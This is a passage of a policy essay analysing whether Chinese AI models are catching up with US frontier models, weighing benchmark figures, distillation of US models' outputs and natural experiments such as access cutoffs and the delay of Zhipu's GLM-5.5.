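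AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the followers had gained ground. But AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether they would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and by the summer they hadn't. A joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

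The gap between the United States and China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to about 9 by November 2025, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group. SCSP read these approximate values off an Epoch AI chart. It also gives later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of 5.

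Figures from the autumn of 2026 conflict on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best US model in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Its figures come from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Stanford's AI Index had already reported a gap of 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

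Percentages like these make a gap look small when both models score well. DeepSeek's score was 3% lower than Anthropic's, but its model lost 14% more points (18.9 out of 100, compared with 16.6). A leader that already scores close to full marks also has little room to show further progress.

The gap was much larger on a harder set of tests, the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed estimated that the Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. In June the gap on this index had been 9 points, with Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51, although GLM-5.2 had matched a US model only 3.4 months older (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The gap appears to have doubled in five months, but Artificial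 Analysis changed its method in between, and it's unclear how much of the increase that explains.

### Why the real gap is probably larger

Developers can train a model to score well on public tests without making it equally good at other work. Private tests are harder to train for, because developers don't have the questions. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, some of which run the models badly.

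Distilled models are especially likely to do well on some tests and badly on others. The smallest student that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems called MATH, compared with 97.3% for R1. On a harder competition, it scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. The MATH scores alone would make the student look nearly as good as its teacher.

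Public release dates also understate the gap when leaders hold back finished models for longer than followers do. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The public sees a gap of six months, but the real gap is eight. If the leader had waited until July, the public would have seen a gap of only three months, although the follower was no faster. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026, so public comparisons in early 2027 may show followers catching up only because of the pause.

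Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He has little to gain from saying so, unless he hopes for more support from his government.

### Other ways to catch up

Followers can also read published research, build on open weights, hire people from the leading companies, rent or smuggle chips, and make discoveries of their own. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for K3. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves buying access to a US model.

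*Keeping up with the GPTs* tries to judge how much each route matters. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so the followers must be making up for the shortage somehow. But a follower gains on the leader only through something that helps the follower more. Published research can spread fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months. But the leaders read the followers' papers too, and researchers move in both directions. The followers' own discoveries probably don't give them an edge either, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power.

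Training on a stronger model's answers mostly helps the follower. The essay's weak guess is that it narrows a tenfold shortage of computing power "several times". If it made each of the follower's chips four times as useful, for example, the follower's disadvantage would fall from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. The evidence is patchy by the essay's own account, and comes largely from small models and a few tests. If the guess is roughly right, though, access to the leader's models is the most important of the routes that favour followers. This doesn't show that sales to followers are the most important route, because much of the access allegedly came through resellers and false accounts that the sellers were trying to block.

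We can't tell from the timing of the catch-up which route mattered. API sales grew between September 2023 and January 2025 while China closed most of the gap, but Chinese developers were also studying published work, using open weights and inventing training methods. Then in 2025 Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold and the gap widened from 3 points to 9. Whether sales appear to help or hurt followers therefore depends on which years we look at.

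The gap tends to move in cycles, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. Leaders find a new approach and pull ahead, then followers reproduce it and catch up. We would see this pattern whether followers learnt from a paper, a former employee or an API. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, also says the convergence doesn't show what caused it.

### Four possible tests

Sudden changes in access would be better evidence than a long trend, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

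In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies abroad. If access drove the catch-up, Chinese models should have started to fall behind about one release cycle later, in the first half of 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap for open-weight models grew from three months to four. But on LiveBench the Chinese models gained, and by June they were 6% behind, a record low at the time, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These results are a poor test of whether access drove the catch-up, because the exclusion failed to remove access. SCSP reports that Anthropic's disclosures of February and June 2026 cited about 49,000 fraudulent accounts.

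The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 cut everyone off from those models, but only for 18 days. Developers of large models work on a release for months, and they could still use Anthropic's older models and those of other US companies. Even if sales were the main cause of catch-up, the shutdown's effect on the gap would have been too small to see. The gap on LiveBench reached its record low that same month, but GLM-5.2, which contributed to the low, must have been largely finished before the shutdown began.

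The stronger defences of autumn 2026 are a more promising test, because they were aimed at distillation and have lasted. If access matters, the heaviest distillers should slow down first, especially in coding and long tasks with software tools. There are signs of this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that the safeguards had slowed its development and that it had therefore begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If that worked well, Moonshot's next model could be nearly as good as it would have been without the safeguards, and the test would wrongly suggest that access didn't matter. The US developers also released better models that autumn, which would have widened the gap even if the Chinese developers had kept their pace.

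The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the most direct evidence so far. Zhipu had planned to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model in November 2026. Reuters reported that it was behind schedule, and one unnamed source said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The source added that new US limits on overseas computing could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later.

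The timing of the first delay fits the safeguards better than the limits. The limits gave existing data centres until February to get a licence, so they can hardly explain why a model due in November was already late. But the new model is about four times as large as the one behind Zhipu's recent releases, and large training runs often go wrong for reasons unrelated to US policy. Zhipu didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment.

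The safeguards explain the timing of Zhipu's releases less well. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that efforts against distillation should first affect smaller updates, which depend on the later stages of training, while limits on computing should mainly affect new flagships (Lin). But Zhipu released an update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while its flagship came late. Still, the update might have been better or earlier with more data from Claude. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but independent tests would be more informative.

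From now on, the effects of the two US measures will be hard to separate in any one company's results. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, so Kimi K4 would normally arrive in early 2027. A person familiar with its operations expects it around mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its foreign computing. Because the loss of computing alone could cause a delay of that length, the delay would be weak evidence about distillation.

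Comparing companies might be more informative. DeepSeek allegedly distils Claude too, but it has been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, so limits on foreign data centres should affect it less than Moonshot. If both fall behind by a similar amount in 2027, losing access to US models' answers is a likely cause. If only Moonshot does, computing power probably mattered more.
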